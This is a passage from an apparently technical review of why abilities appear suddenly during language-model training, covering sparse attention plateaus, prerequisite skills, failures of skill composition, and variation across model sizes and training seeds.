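Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on a prompt and then measured the combined effect on the same prompt, which favours a large result. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls that would make this kind of test stricter. One patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, and the other takes the patch from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens. An effect counts as evidence for the circuit only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

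Using single prompts also matters, because performance on different prompts for the same ability jumped at different times. The researchers suspect that a model learns how to copy and when to copy with separate circuits. For the repetition task, they compared the 16 most effective heads for two prompts in seven runs of the largest model. On average, six heads were on both lists, whereas chance would give one or two. The overlap ranged from two to ten heads across the runs. Some of the heads evidently belong to the ability in general, but the top 16 for one prompt are not a reliable list of the heads in the circuit.

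Before ranking the heads, the researchers removed any head whose attention to the first token had increased at every position. Many of the most effective heads were such attention sinks, especially at early checkpoints. Separating them from heads with a recognisable function is reasonable, and Xu also recommends it, because sinks can outrank the heads responsible for an ability when sinks are very common. But the filter removed heads whose new patterns made the right answer more likely. A head that stops adding misleading information may be part of why the ability appears, even if its pattern reveals little about the task. The filter was also broad. Judging by the chance levels that the researchers report, it left between about 120 and 270 of the largest model's 384 heads.

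All of these models have fewer than half a billion weights, and the abilities are simple. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and more complex abilities may behave differently.

### One sparse pattern that is hard to find

A rival explanation for the same results is that a single sparse attention pattern, which picks out a few positions from many, is hard to learn. The rest of the network may already be in place, and the ability appears when the pattern does, so this explanation doesn't assume that a circuit needs all its parts at once. Baherwani and colleagues lean towards it and trained small transformers on two artificial tasks to study it.

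In the linear-map task, the network reads 16 random bits and has to output 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. The relevant input bits stay the same throughout training, but the network has to learn which ones they are. A one-layer network's loss fell in steps, and the network learned one output bit at each step. At one step, two heads' attention narrowed at the same time onto the three input bits that determine that step's output bit.

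When the researchers added a constant bonus to the heads' attention scores for the right positions, the steps disappeared and the network learned the task almost at once. With eight relevant bits instead of three, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, while one with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000. Patterns that covered about half the positions were the hardest to learn, which fits the number of possible patterns. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 560 to choose three and 12,870 to choose eight. This count is only a rough guide to difficulty, because Barak and colleagues' parity experiments suggest that networks do not find such sets by blind search.

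The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Each training sequence follows one of 256 rules, and the network has to infer the rule from earlier rows. It always has to look at the same three cells of the previous row, but longer rows put more cells in the context. The plateau was longer for longer rows, and with 512 cells per row no network made progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus on the correct cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length.

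Changing the number of rules or colours hardly affected the plateau, except where it made the task unlearnable. This is perhaps the best evidence for the rival interpretation. More rules make the rest of the computation harder, so they should have delayed the attention pattern if learning it depended on learning the rest.

The evidence on whether more heads help is mixed. Baherwani and colleagues found that more heads lowered the final loss on both tasks, and they suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently. But in *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found that doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau on a different task by about 12 per cent. They did not adjust the learning rate for each network size, which may have contributed to the longer plateau.

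Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, observed a plateau in a transformer with one layer and one head, so the head had no other head to depend on. The model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, then must output the first number, followed by the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17.

During the plateau, the network had already learned a partial solution. It got the first output right, which requires only copying, and filled most of the remaining positions with repeated numbers. Networks also learned partial solutions to other tasks. One that had to rearrange a list produced the right items in the wrong order, and one that had to add two numbers got only the leading digit right.

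The attention pattern also improved before the loss did. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the positions needed for each output rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. These interventions show that attention affects when the loss drops.

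They then fixed some weights at their final values from an earlier run and trained the others from scratch. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the attention and embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), but remained when they fixed a layer of neurons, or the embeddings and output weights. In the simplest version of the product model, fixing any part this way shortens the plateau, so the results seem better explained by one difficult pattern than by several parts that depend on each other.

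But the comparison is not quite fair, because later layers can adapt to whatever a finished attention layer outputs, while a new attention layer has to produce the kind of input that a finished layer of neurons was trained on. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by clamping outputs rather than weights.

The "single" pattern also has parts. With only one of the two numbers in a sum, the network can rule out just one of the 17 possible answers. In the linear-map task, having two of the three relevant bits does not help at all. Attending to only some of the right positions is therefore nearly useless, so the positions depend on each other as the parts of a circuit might. Tasks in which each output depends on one position were much easier. Gopalani and Hu found only very brief plateaus for copying and reversing a list, and no plateau in the loss when the network had to repeat its first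 number. Some of the difficulty of learning a sparse pattern may therefore come from a single head needing several positions at once.

### Why attention waits for the output weights

Zucchet and colleagues analysed a task in which only one position matters, which removes that complication. The input is a sequence of *T* vectors, each with *d* random numbers, and the correct output is a fixed matrix times the last vector. Their simplified model multiplies a weighted average of the vectors by a learned matrix. It has to learn both to attend to the last vector and to apply the right matrix.

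Let *w* measure how far the model's matrix has moved towards the right one, and let *g* be the lead of the last vector's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and attention starts evenly spread, so the last vector gets a share of 1/*T*. Near the start, gradient flow gives

d*w*/d*t* = λ × (1 + *g*) and d*g*/d*t* = λ × *w*, with λ = 1/(√*d* × *T*).

The score gets no push while *w* is zero. The matrix gets a weak push immediately, because even attention already passes on a little of the last vector. The matrix therefore moves first, attention follows, and each then speeds up the other. The solution is *w* = sinh(λ*t*) and *g* = cosh(λ*t*) − 1, and substituting it into the loss gives

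L = ½ − (λ/2) × sinh(2λ*t*).

The time until the loss has fallen by a share ε of its starting value is then approximately

(√*d* × *T*/2) × ln(2ε × √*d* × *T*).

The paper's appendix includes the 2 inside the logarithm, but its main text leaves it out. Under the formula, the plateau roughly doubles when the sequence is twice as long or the vectors have four times as many numbers. Simulations of the simplified model agreed with this. The plateau, measured until the loss had fallen by 80 per cent, lasted about 1.51 × *T*^0.99 × *d*^0.49.

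The full equations also show what happens if one of the two parts is complete from the start. The table uses sequences of 512 vectors with 64 numbers each. Its first row comes from the fitted formula, and the other rows come from solving the equations.

| Held at its finished value | Left to learn | Time until the loss has fallen by 80% | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Attention and matrix | About 5,600 | A plateau, then a sudden drop |
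| The matrix | Attention | About 530 | A plateau, then a sudden drop |
| Attention | The matrix | About 50 | A smooth exponential fall |

Attention has its own plateau because of the softmax. The signal for a position's score is proportional to the share of attention it already gets, which is only 1/512 at the start. Once the matrix is finished, the share *s* at first grows roughly as d*s*/d*t* = *s*², and it takes about 500 of the 530 units of time to reach 5 per cent.

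Both readings are therefore correct for this model. The pattern is hard to learn even when everything else is ready, and its dependence on the matrix makes the wait about ten times longer. The two parts clearly depend on each other, yet the table shows the same asymmetry as Gopalani and Hu's experiment, so the asymmetry is not evidence against mutual dependence. Their main network had no softmax, so its plateau must have a somewhat different cause. They found that the plateau was longer with a softmax.

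Zucchet and colleagues also tested the dependence by changing the data so that one vector often appeared in the last position. This helps the model learn what its matrix should do with that vector, and this partial progress gives attention a stronger signal. Better attention then helps with all the other vectors. If the vector appears in half the examples and *d* is 64, the theory predicts a plateau about a quarter as long. In simulations, the plateau also shortened when measured on test data without the repetition.

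They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a similar task, with the relevant vector in a random position and marked with a label. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and doubling *d* made it 2.4 times as long. A harder output side delayed the ability here, unlike in the cellular automata. The results may differ because adding rules does not necessarily weaken the first signal that attention receives, but nobody has tested this.

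Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) prove the same dependence for a one-head transformer in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*. The transformer has to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, which is not specified in advance. Training only the attention or only the output weights fails for at least one choice of symbol. Taking one step on the attention and then training the output weights also fails. Training succeeds with one step on the output weights, one step on the attention, and then further training of the output weights. Muşat and colleagues derived the same order for induction heads.

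In the cases so far, the attention pattern depends on weights that use what it retrieves, not on a second pattern. Zucchet and colleagues studied two patterns with an associative recall task, in which a four-layer transformer reads pairs of tokens and then has to give the partner of one of them. This requires an induction circuit. The attention that joins each pair and the attention that selects the right pair formed together in a single jump. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau 4.8 times as long, far more than doubling the sequence length did in the task with one pattern. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that each pattern adds to the effect of length because the network has to learn both together. Muşat and colleagues' theory predicts a factor of about four for their simplified network, which is reasonably close. The support is indirect, though, because the two tasks differ in other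 ways and the effect of length also varied with the optimiser.

Several patterns can also appear one after another without needing each other. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depends on three groups of earlier positions. The groups' contributions add up, so attending to any one group is useful alone. The networks still learned the patterns in stages: all heads first attended to the most important group, and then one head after another moved to a different group. With three equally important groups, the network learned one and then the other two together. A series of jumps, or two patterns forming at once, is therefore weak evidence that an ability depends on having all the patterns. Within each stage, however, the network learned the attention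 pattern and the matching output weights together.

These results make it likely that attention patterns in language models depend on other weights while the patterns are forming. The circuit explanation is usually about two heads that depend on each other, and the results don't show how often that happens.

### Suppressing a pattern during training

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* instead removed the training signal for copying by leaving out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. The usual sudden transition did not occur, but heads with a weak induction pattern still formed. Previous-token information has other uses, so later heads may use it even when copying is not rewarded.

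Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, suppressed an attention pattern directly. They trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads come to attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the verb that a noun is the object of. To measure this, they picked the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often its strongest attention fell on the correct word. They tested the model's grammar with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

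In three runs, attention to grammatical neighbours rose abruptly at around 20,000 training steps, at the start of a steep fall in the loss. This attention then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the grammar score began to rise sharply a little later. Both rises were still abrupt when the researchers measured them with attention weights and relative probabilities instead of counts of correct answers.

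To test whether the attention was necessary, they added a loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatical neighbours. The table gives averages over three runs of each version after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

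Neither sudden rise clearly occurred with the penalty. When the researchers changed the timing of the first rise, the second still came after it. This supports the view that the first rise is a prerequisite for the second, and is stronger evidence than switching off attention heads in a trained model.

The result does not fully support Chen and colleagues' statement that the attention is necessary for complex grammar. The penalised models still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for ordinary ones, so they had learned another way to handle many of the sentences. Rewarding the attention did not improve the grammar score, and across 25 public BERT runs, the researchers found no correlation between the strength of the attention and either grammar or loss. The attention could still be a prerequisite if a model needs only a certain amount of it. In the rewarded models, the grammar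 score did begin to rise before the attention had levelled off.

Prerequisite order also requires the model to complete the ability by learning something else after the attention pattern, and nobody has identified what that is here. It does not explain why the attention pattern itself appeared so suddenly, either. The penalty may have affected more than grammar, because grammatical neighbours are often close together and the penalised models paid less attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause may be something closely associated with the attention they measured.

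A brief penalty had a different effect, which depended on when the researchers removed it. A model under the penalty improved suddenly at around 6,000 steps, apparently by making more use of distant words. When the researchers removed the penalty before this change, at 3,000 steps, attention to grammatical neighbours appeared earlier and more strongly than usual. The loss was also slightly lower, though the advantage faded with longer training. When they removed it after the change, attention to grammatical neighbours never made its usual jump. Removing it during the change produced the worst models on every measure. The two ways of predicting a hidden word therefore compete. As in Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains, when an ability appears can depend on a competing solution as well as on the ability's own parts.

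## Whether parts are learned before wholes, and whether having the parts is enough

Chen and colleagues studied a single suspected prerequisite, attention to grammatical neighbours. If language models commonly learn prerequisites first, many abilities should appear during training only after the simpler abilities that make them up. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this for dozens of abilities in open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights.

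### The order in which models pass tests

The researchers used 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, making it plural or translating it, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming the "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals. They defined a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold, 80 per cent in their main comparison. They sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion tokens of training, so neighbouring checkpoints were very roughly 15 to 50 billion tokens apart.

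The simple tasks that a composite task chains together, called its parents, tend to emerge before it does. In 54 of the 76 cases counted, the composite emerged no earlier than either parent. In 19 cases it emerged before only one parent, and in three before both. If the three tasks emerged in random order, and never at the same checkpoint, each of these outcomes would occur about 25 times.

All three cases in which the composite beat both parents involve giving a first letter. One likely reason is that the simple test is harder than the step it is meant to measure, because it uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words. Some composites also allow shortcuts. A model asked for the first letter of a word's French translation will sometimes be right if it gives the first letter of the English word.

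The models learned abilities in a similar order, although they were trained on different data. Copying came early in every model, and translation and multi-step arithmetic came late. The rank correlation between two models' orderings averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

This agreement depends on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues dated emergence to the point where a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and with 80 per cent of the best accuracy it was 0.50. They argue that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. This is a fair objection, since a model that never gets beyond 4 per cent accuracy would be counted as having acquired the ability at 2 per cent. But fixed thresholds can also mislead, because they put all the tasks a model never passes in joint last place. Two models that fail the same hard tasks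 will therefore agree about those tasks without having learned them in any order.

The researchers also used the accuracy curves of other tasks to predict how accuracy on a composite would develop during training. For each task, they averaged a model's internal vectors over correctly answered prompts, and they gave more weight to tasks whose vectors were similar to the composite's. The predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average when they used all other tasks, and by 24 when they used only the simple ones. The shapes of the curves still matched almost as well, with the average squared correlation falling from 0.75 to 0.69. The curves of simple tasks can therefore be used to predict roughly when a composite will improve, but not how good the model will be at it.

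Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that composites share something their parents lack. This could be a general ability to chain operations. But composites could also score lower because two things have to go right, or the prediction could have become worse because it was based on fewer curves.

### Why this order is weak evidence about circuits

The dependencies in this study describe how the researchers built the tasks, as they point out. These dependencies don't show that a model builds the composite from the same parts.

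All-or-nothing scoring would produce much the same order even if the skills had no effect on each other's learning. When both parents are at 85 per cent, and so past the threshold, the composite would still be at about 72 per cent. Composites that never emerge also favour the expected order, because they cannot come before their parents. Fourteen of the 38 composites involve spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on these usually stayed at zero throughout training.

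A test of behaviour can also suggest the wrong time for when a part formed. To pass a test on capitals, a model needs the heads that capitalise and must work out from the examples in the prompt what to do, so the heads may exist well before the model passes. The test also doesn't show whether the model uses the same heads when it capitalises a word within a longer task. The checkpoints are far too widely spaced to show the order in which internal parts form. Pythia's induction heads, for example, had formed within about 2 billion tokens, probably before the second of these checkpoints.

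To show that one skill is a prerequisite for another, researchers need to add or withhold the first during training and see whether this affects the second. They have run such experiments mainly in small networks with artificial tasks.

### Skills that depend on other skills by design

Skills can appear one after another even when neither depends on the other. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a network that learned two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after finishing the common one, yet the rarer task took just twice as long to learn, not ten times as long. The paper traces this to the Adam optimiser. In an extreme version of Adam, every weight moves by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the total loss. The common task determines nearly all of these directions until its gradient has almost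 vanished, after which the rarer task starts to influence them.

The same paper tests whether learning one task really depends on having learned others. The network learned three parities with equal frequency: one of bits 1 and 2, one of bits 3 and 4, and one of all four bits. It began to learn the third just after perfecting the other two. When the researchers replaced the third with a parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. The two four-bit parities are equally hard in isolation, so the network must have used something it learned from the first two parities.

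The paper's simplified model of these runs multiplies the third skill's learning speed by (*s*₁ × *s*₂)^γ, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the levels of the first two skills, from 0 to 1. The paper describes this factor as a soft version of "and". But with the stated γ of 0.01, the factor is already 0.91 when both skills are at 1 per cent, so it would barely slow the third skill. Only a large exponent would delay that skill until the others were nearly complete.

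Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a stronger effect with a longer parity. Each input has 64 random bits and four switches, and each switch stands for a fixed set of four bits that the network has to discover. If one switch is on, the answer is the parity of its set. If all four are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 bits in the four sets. When training included the four single-switch tasks as well as this composite task, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When networks trained only on the composite, none of the 40 learned it.

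Some of the benefit of training on the simple tasks must come from something other than reusing finished parts. A network with two hidden layers could compute the four short parities in the first and combine them in the second, and having a second hidden layer did help. But 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the composite, though more slowly. As Michaud and colleagues note, these networks could not build on the results of an earlier layer, yet they still did better than networks trained on the composite alone.

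The network may learn from the simple tasks which bits matter. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The control in *Physics of Skill Learning* has the same ambiguity, because the network had not yet had to single out the unrelated bits. Teaching a network which bits matter without teaching it their parities would separate the two explanations.

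Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say they don't know how strong such effects are in realistic training. They point out that people can train a self-driving car's network without a broad collection of text.

### When the whole comes first

Whether a part is a prerequisite may depend on the training mixture. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the answer to the "parent" task and one further parity define the "child" task. When children appeared in training 1.1 times as often as parents, the networks learned the parents first. When children appeared five times as often, with the functions unchanged, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a route that bypassed the parent. Such differences in frequency could also explain why language models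 learned some composites before their parents.

These tasks also show that a part can be useful by itself even when the whole needs both parts. The children use an operation called NAND, whose output is 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise 1. Suppose a network has learned one input but can only guess the other. Half the time, the known input is 0 and the output is certain to be 1. The other half, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The lowest achievable average loss is therefore half a bit, compared with 0.81 bits if the network has learned neither input. Minniti and colleagues found that the loss on a composed task paused near half a bit after the network had learned one part, then fell sharply when it learned the other.

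If the operation had been parity instead of NAND, the loss would have stayed at one bit until the network had both inputs. So whether an ability appears suddenly when the network learns the last part depends partly on the operation that combines the parts. People who give the circuit explanation have often assumed an operation like parity, where having only some of the parts doesn't reduce the loss.

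### All-or-nothing rewards

In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) mathematically analysed how an agent learns composite tasks from rewards (reinforcement learning). "Shaping" means training an animal on parts of a task before the whole. In their model, a separate small network handles each part, and the agent adds up the networks' outputs using weights that it also learns. The agent makes *T* two-way choices per episode and learns from the episode only if every choice was right.

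When an agent is rewarded only if every choice is correct, learning one part speeds up learning of the others, even though no part uses another's output. An agent that guesses on eight two-way choices gets a reward in one episode out of 256. If one well-trained part raises the chance of each correct choice to 75 per cent, the agent gets a reward in 10 per cent of episodes, and all the parts then learn from those. In the joint scoring described so far, the strict score changes only what an observer sees. When it is also the reward, the parts depend on each other during learning.

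Training the parts separately first is faster in this model, especially for long episodes and poor starting weights. Ignoring constant factors, learning *K* parts takes *K* × 2^(*T* − 2) units of time, and learning to combine them then takes *P*^(2 − *T*), where *T* is the number of choices in an episode and *P* is the chance of a correct choice at the start of the second stage. With two parts, eight choices and *P* at two thirds, the parts take 128 units and the combination about 11. Separate training is also more robust to noise in the weights that combine the parts. But combining is this fast because the model assumes that the outputs only have to be added up and that the parts can't interfere with each other.

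### Parts that work alone and fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) directly tests whether working parts are enough. In the study, language models were taught skills with soft prompts. A soft prompt is a block of learned vectors (here, 20) that goes in front of the input in place of ordinary words. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

One group of skills edits strings of digits. For example, a left shift turns 26647378 into 66473782, and swapping each pair of neighbours then gives 66747328. The researchers trained each skill separately. To test a pair in one call, they gave the model both blocks followed by the digits, and it had to produce the final string immediately. To test a pair in two calls, they had the model write out the result of the first skill, then gave it that result as the input for the second.

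Four models were trained on digit skills and three on skills for editing short records. When a model had to apply two skills in one call, average accuracy was between 0.9 and 7.6 per cent. With one skill per call, it was between 88.2 and 100 per cent. The 88.2 per cent average includes a run in which one skill had failed to train, and without that run it is 98.1 per cent. The models therefore had both skills and could apply one to the other's result, but could not carry out both in a single call.

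The models could do two operations in one call. When the digit skills were combined with operations that the model already knew and that had appeared beside them in training, median accuracy was 100 per cent. Position was part of the problem with new partners. An empty gap of 20 positions between a block and the digits suppressed 63 of 66 skills that had worked without it. After the researchers trained the skills to tolerate inserted material, every skill on the smallest model scored 100 per cent alone, but the median for pairs was still 0.3 per cent.

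They next trained skills alongside a finished partner, then replaced that partner with another block that performed the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90 per cent on its own. The table gives median accuracy in one call.

| Partner at test time | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The block used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A different block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
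| A block for an operation not used in training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Two parts that do the same job are not always interchangeable. Singh and colleagues saw this in the induction circuit, where a second layer learned much faster on top of a first layer trained from the same starting weights than on one trained from different weights. Even a complete list of what the parts do may therefore leave out an essential detail, the form in which each part passes on its result.

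Soft prompts are only indirect evidence about circuits that form in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. In pretraining, all the parts change together, and every text that needs two of them pushes them towards forms that fit. The researchers trained the soft prompts separately and then joined them, so training never pushed them to fit together. A soft prompt is also an unusual input that steers circuits already in the model rather than adding a new one, and two such inputs can disturb each other in ways that two sets of heads might not. The study shows that parts that work separately can fail when combined, but it doesn't measure how often this delays an ability in ordinary training.

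Ordinary prompts can cause a similar failure. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models by giving them worked examples of two simple tasks and of their combination, each marked with its own symbols. One pair of tasks was replacing words with their opposites and swapping the order of words. More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at the combination. The models tended to match the question to one simple task and carry out only that one. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote the simple examples as combined examples with a step missing, which showed where each skill belonged. The models already had the skills but failed to recognise that the question called for both.

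### Right answers without the middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied a more natural case, facts learned in pretraining, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* They used 18 two-step tasks, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's year of birth. Even when the Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights got every separate step right, it failed at the whole task in 20 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of cases in which it knew all the steps did not correlate with the share in which it could also do the whole.

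This gap already excludes errors in the separate steps, so multiplying error rates can't explain it. On a set of four tasks, it fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the largest, which has 405 billion weights. It was also smaller for models that reason in writing before they answer, at 18 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of the failures may come from the prompt, which gave ten examples of inputs and answers without naming the steps. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster as models grew.

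They then examined the correct answers. At each layer, they applied the model's output step to its unfinished vectors to see which words the model was closest to producing. When the 3-billion-parameter model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite clearly showed up in the middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not show up at all. In 82 per cent of examples, the intermediate value was either clearly visible or almost absent.

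Whether the model went through the middle value or straight to the answer had little to do with its accuracy. Tasks in which the middle value was visible were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy, and the middle value was often visible when the answer was wrong. How the model represents the words predicted which route it took. If adding one fixed vector to the inputs of a task brought them close to the answers, the model tended to go straight to the answer.

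A value can be visible in a vector without the model using it, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also tried activation patching, putting the vector that held the middle value for one word into the run for another. In the opposites tasks, the original answer became much weaker and the answer for the other word became stronger, so the model was using the middle value. The effect was smaller in tasks about products and companies, and smaller still where the middle value had not been visible. The direct route is harder to establish because a model could hold the director's name in a form that this method doesn't detect. A second way of reading the vectors gave similar but weaker results.

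If some answers bypass the middle step, the two-part circuit that a researcher would draw for the task does not produce those answers. The network could learn them before it could name the director, and switching off the heads that retrieve directors would not make them less accurate. Any sudden improvement on such answers would need another explanation. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick studied finished models and did not track how either route develops during training.

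### The part that is always missing

Defenders of the circuit explanation can say that a model which has both skills but can't combine them must lack a connecting part that passes the result of one to the other. This is sometimes true. In the induction circuit, for example, the second head has to read its inputs from the right parts of the vectors. But if researchers may assume a missing connection after every failure, no result can count against the explanation, whether or not the ability appears.

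Researchers can test the explanation if, before looking for the connecting part, they specify what it receives, what it passes on and how to measure it. Singh and colleagues had described the connecting step in the induction circuit this precisely, which let them clamp it. If the explanation is right, adding the part should produce the ability, while an equally large but unrelated change should not. Removing the part from a model that already has the ability should leave both skills working separately and break only their combination.

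A proposed connecting part should also explain more than the failure it was introduced to explain. If composite tasks share a general chaining ability, as the bottleneck in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* might suggest, then composites with quite different component skills should improve at about the same time in a given model. A general connector learned on some pairs of skills should also help with pairs the model has not been trained to combine.

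The soft-prompt researchers ran a version of this last test on one set of digit skills in their smallest model. They trained a connecting block of 20 vectors on many pairs of skills at once, then tried it with first skills that were not in the training pairs. With the longer of two training periods, accuracy was 72 per cent on the training pairs and 9 per cent on the new ones, compared with about 6 per cent without any repair. Adjusting the second skill itself gave 90 per cent on the training pairs and 10 per cent on new ones. The connecting block was not fully accurate even on its training pairs, so a better one might exist. Still, these repairs seem to have taught the model particular combinations rather than a general way of connecting skills.

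The researchers also looked for the fault inside the models by copying internal values from a working run into a failing one. In 19 of 30 cases on the smaller models, this raised accuracy by at least 10 points. But the best place to copy them varied from case to case, and no single shared location or small set of heads passed the tests they had set. They conclude that they have not found the mechanism, so for these skills "a missing connection" so far means only that the parts don't work together.

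## Why an ability appears at some model sizes and in only some training runs

The experiments described so far followed parts within a network as it trained, but the best-known jumps in ability are between finished models of different sizes. Missing parts could cause these jumps in two ways. A small model may have too few layers or heads to hold the whole circuit, in which case more training won't help. Or it may have enough of both but be unlikely to complete the circuit before training ends. In that case, the threshold in size appears because larger models are more likely to complete the circuit in time, and some training runs of a small model will succeed.

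### Too few layers for a chain of steps

The clearest case of a minimum depth is the retrieval problem from *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, by Tiberiu Muşat. The model has to follow a chain of links, as in "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". With a single link, this is the copying task that an induction head performs.

The proof tracks how far information can travel. It assumes that a position can attend to another only if the two already share an item, such as a symbol, and that it then receives everything the other position holds. The items form a line from the question to the answer, and each position starts with two neighbouring items. In each layer, a position can merge its stretch of the line with overlapping stretches on both sides, which at most roughly triples its length. After *t* layers the stretch contains no more than 3^*t* + 1 items,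 so it cannot span a chain of *D* links if 3^*t* is less than 2*D*.

This bound can be tightened. The question is at one end of the line, so its stretch can grow in only one direction, and the same argument requires 3^*t* to be at least 4*D* + 1. For one link, this gives two layers, which is what induction heads normally need, whereas the published bound gives one. Two layers allow at most two links, three allow at most six, and four allow at most twenty. Real networks need more layers because each position can store only limited information and can only look backwards. But the required depth grows so slowly with the number of links that the bound alone can't explain an ability that first appears in models with dozens of layers.

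Muşat also trained 64 small networks with one to eight layers on chains of five links and scored them on every symbol along the chain. Later symbols needed more layers. The mirage critique therefore doesn't hold for a chain of fixed length, which requires a minimum number of layers. But a network that is one layer short can still follow shorter chains, so the average score on text with chains of many lengths might improve gradually as layers are added.

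Networks with enough layers could still fail. When training scored only the last symbol, all 64 networks failed, even with eight layers and chains of three links. Scoring the intermediate symbols as well let a network build the circuit one head at a time. In a 24-layer network, an induction head that found the first symbol appeared abruptly a little over halfway through training. Another head soon used its output to find the second symbol, and two more heads then extended the chain. Each head appeared after the one whose output it needed, and the networks always learned the symbols in the order of the chain.

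Without the intermediate scores, several undeveloped parts have to improve together. In the product model, going from three such parts to four makes the wait fifty times as long. The failed networks trained for only 10,000 steps, so they may have needed longer training rather than more layers.

The finished circuits also differed across three 12-layer networks. The first useful head did the same job in all three, but the later heads divided the work differently. Each network used four heads, although three would have been enough. A minimum size calculated from one known circuit may therefore be too high if a smaller circuit can do the same task.

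### How a deadline becomes a threshold in size

The product model also shows how a model with enough capacity for an ability can fail to learn it. With three equal parts that start at 0.01, the output reaches its finished value at about time 100. Suppose the starting value varies uniformly between 0.005 and 0.015 across runs, and every run stops at time 100. About 49 per cent of the runs will then have an output above 0.99, and 46 per cent will still be below 0.01. Only 5 per cent will be in between, because the rise is so short compared with the plateau. The runs form two clusters even though the output is continuous and only the starting value differs between runs.

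Suppose also that larger models start with less crude versions of the parts, perhaps because they have more attention heads. The share of runs that finish in time then changes as follows.

| Starting values compared with the first example | Share of runs above 0.99 at time 100 |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 0% |
| 0.8 times as large | 24% |
| The same | 49% |
| 1.25 times as large | 69% |
| 1.5 times as large | 83% |
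| Twice as large | Over 99% |

The chance of success rises gradually with model size, but each run almost always succeeds or fails completely. A researcher who trained one model of each size would see a jump somewhere in the middle of this table, and luck would determine exactly where.

The Pythia models are consistent with this. Larger ones acquire abilities earlier, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the repetition task. Baherwani and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning attention patterns faster.

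### Hundreds of runs at each size

Ten runs are too few to show the shape of the distribution. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether small transformers could apply a rule to longer problems than those in training. They used 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, a network sees two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out every number from one to the other. The networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers of 40 digits.

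At many network sizes, the runs split into a cluster that failed and a cluster that did well. As the addition networks got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The average accuracy rose more smoothly, and the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent mostly did too.

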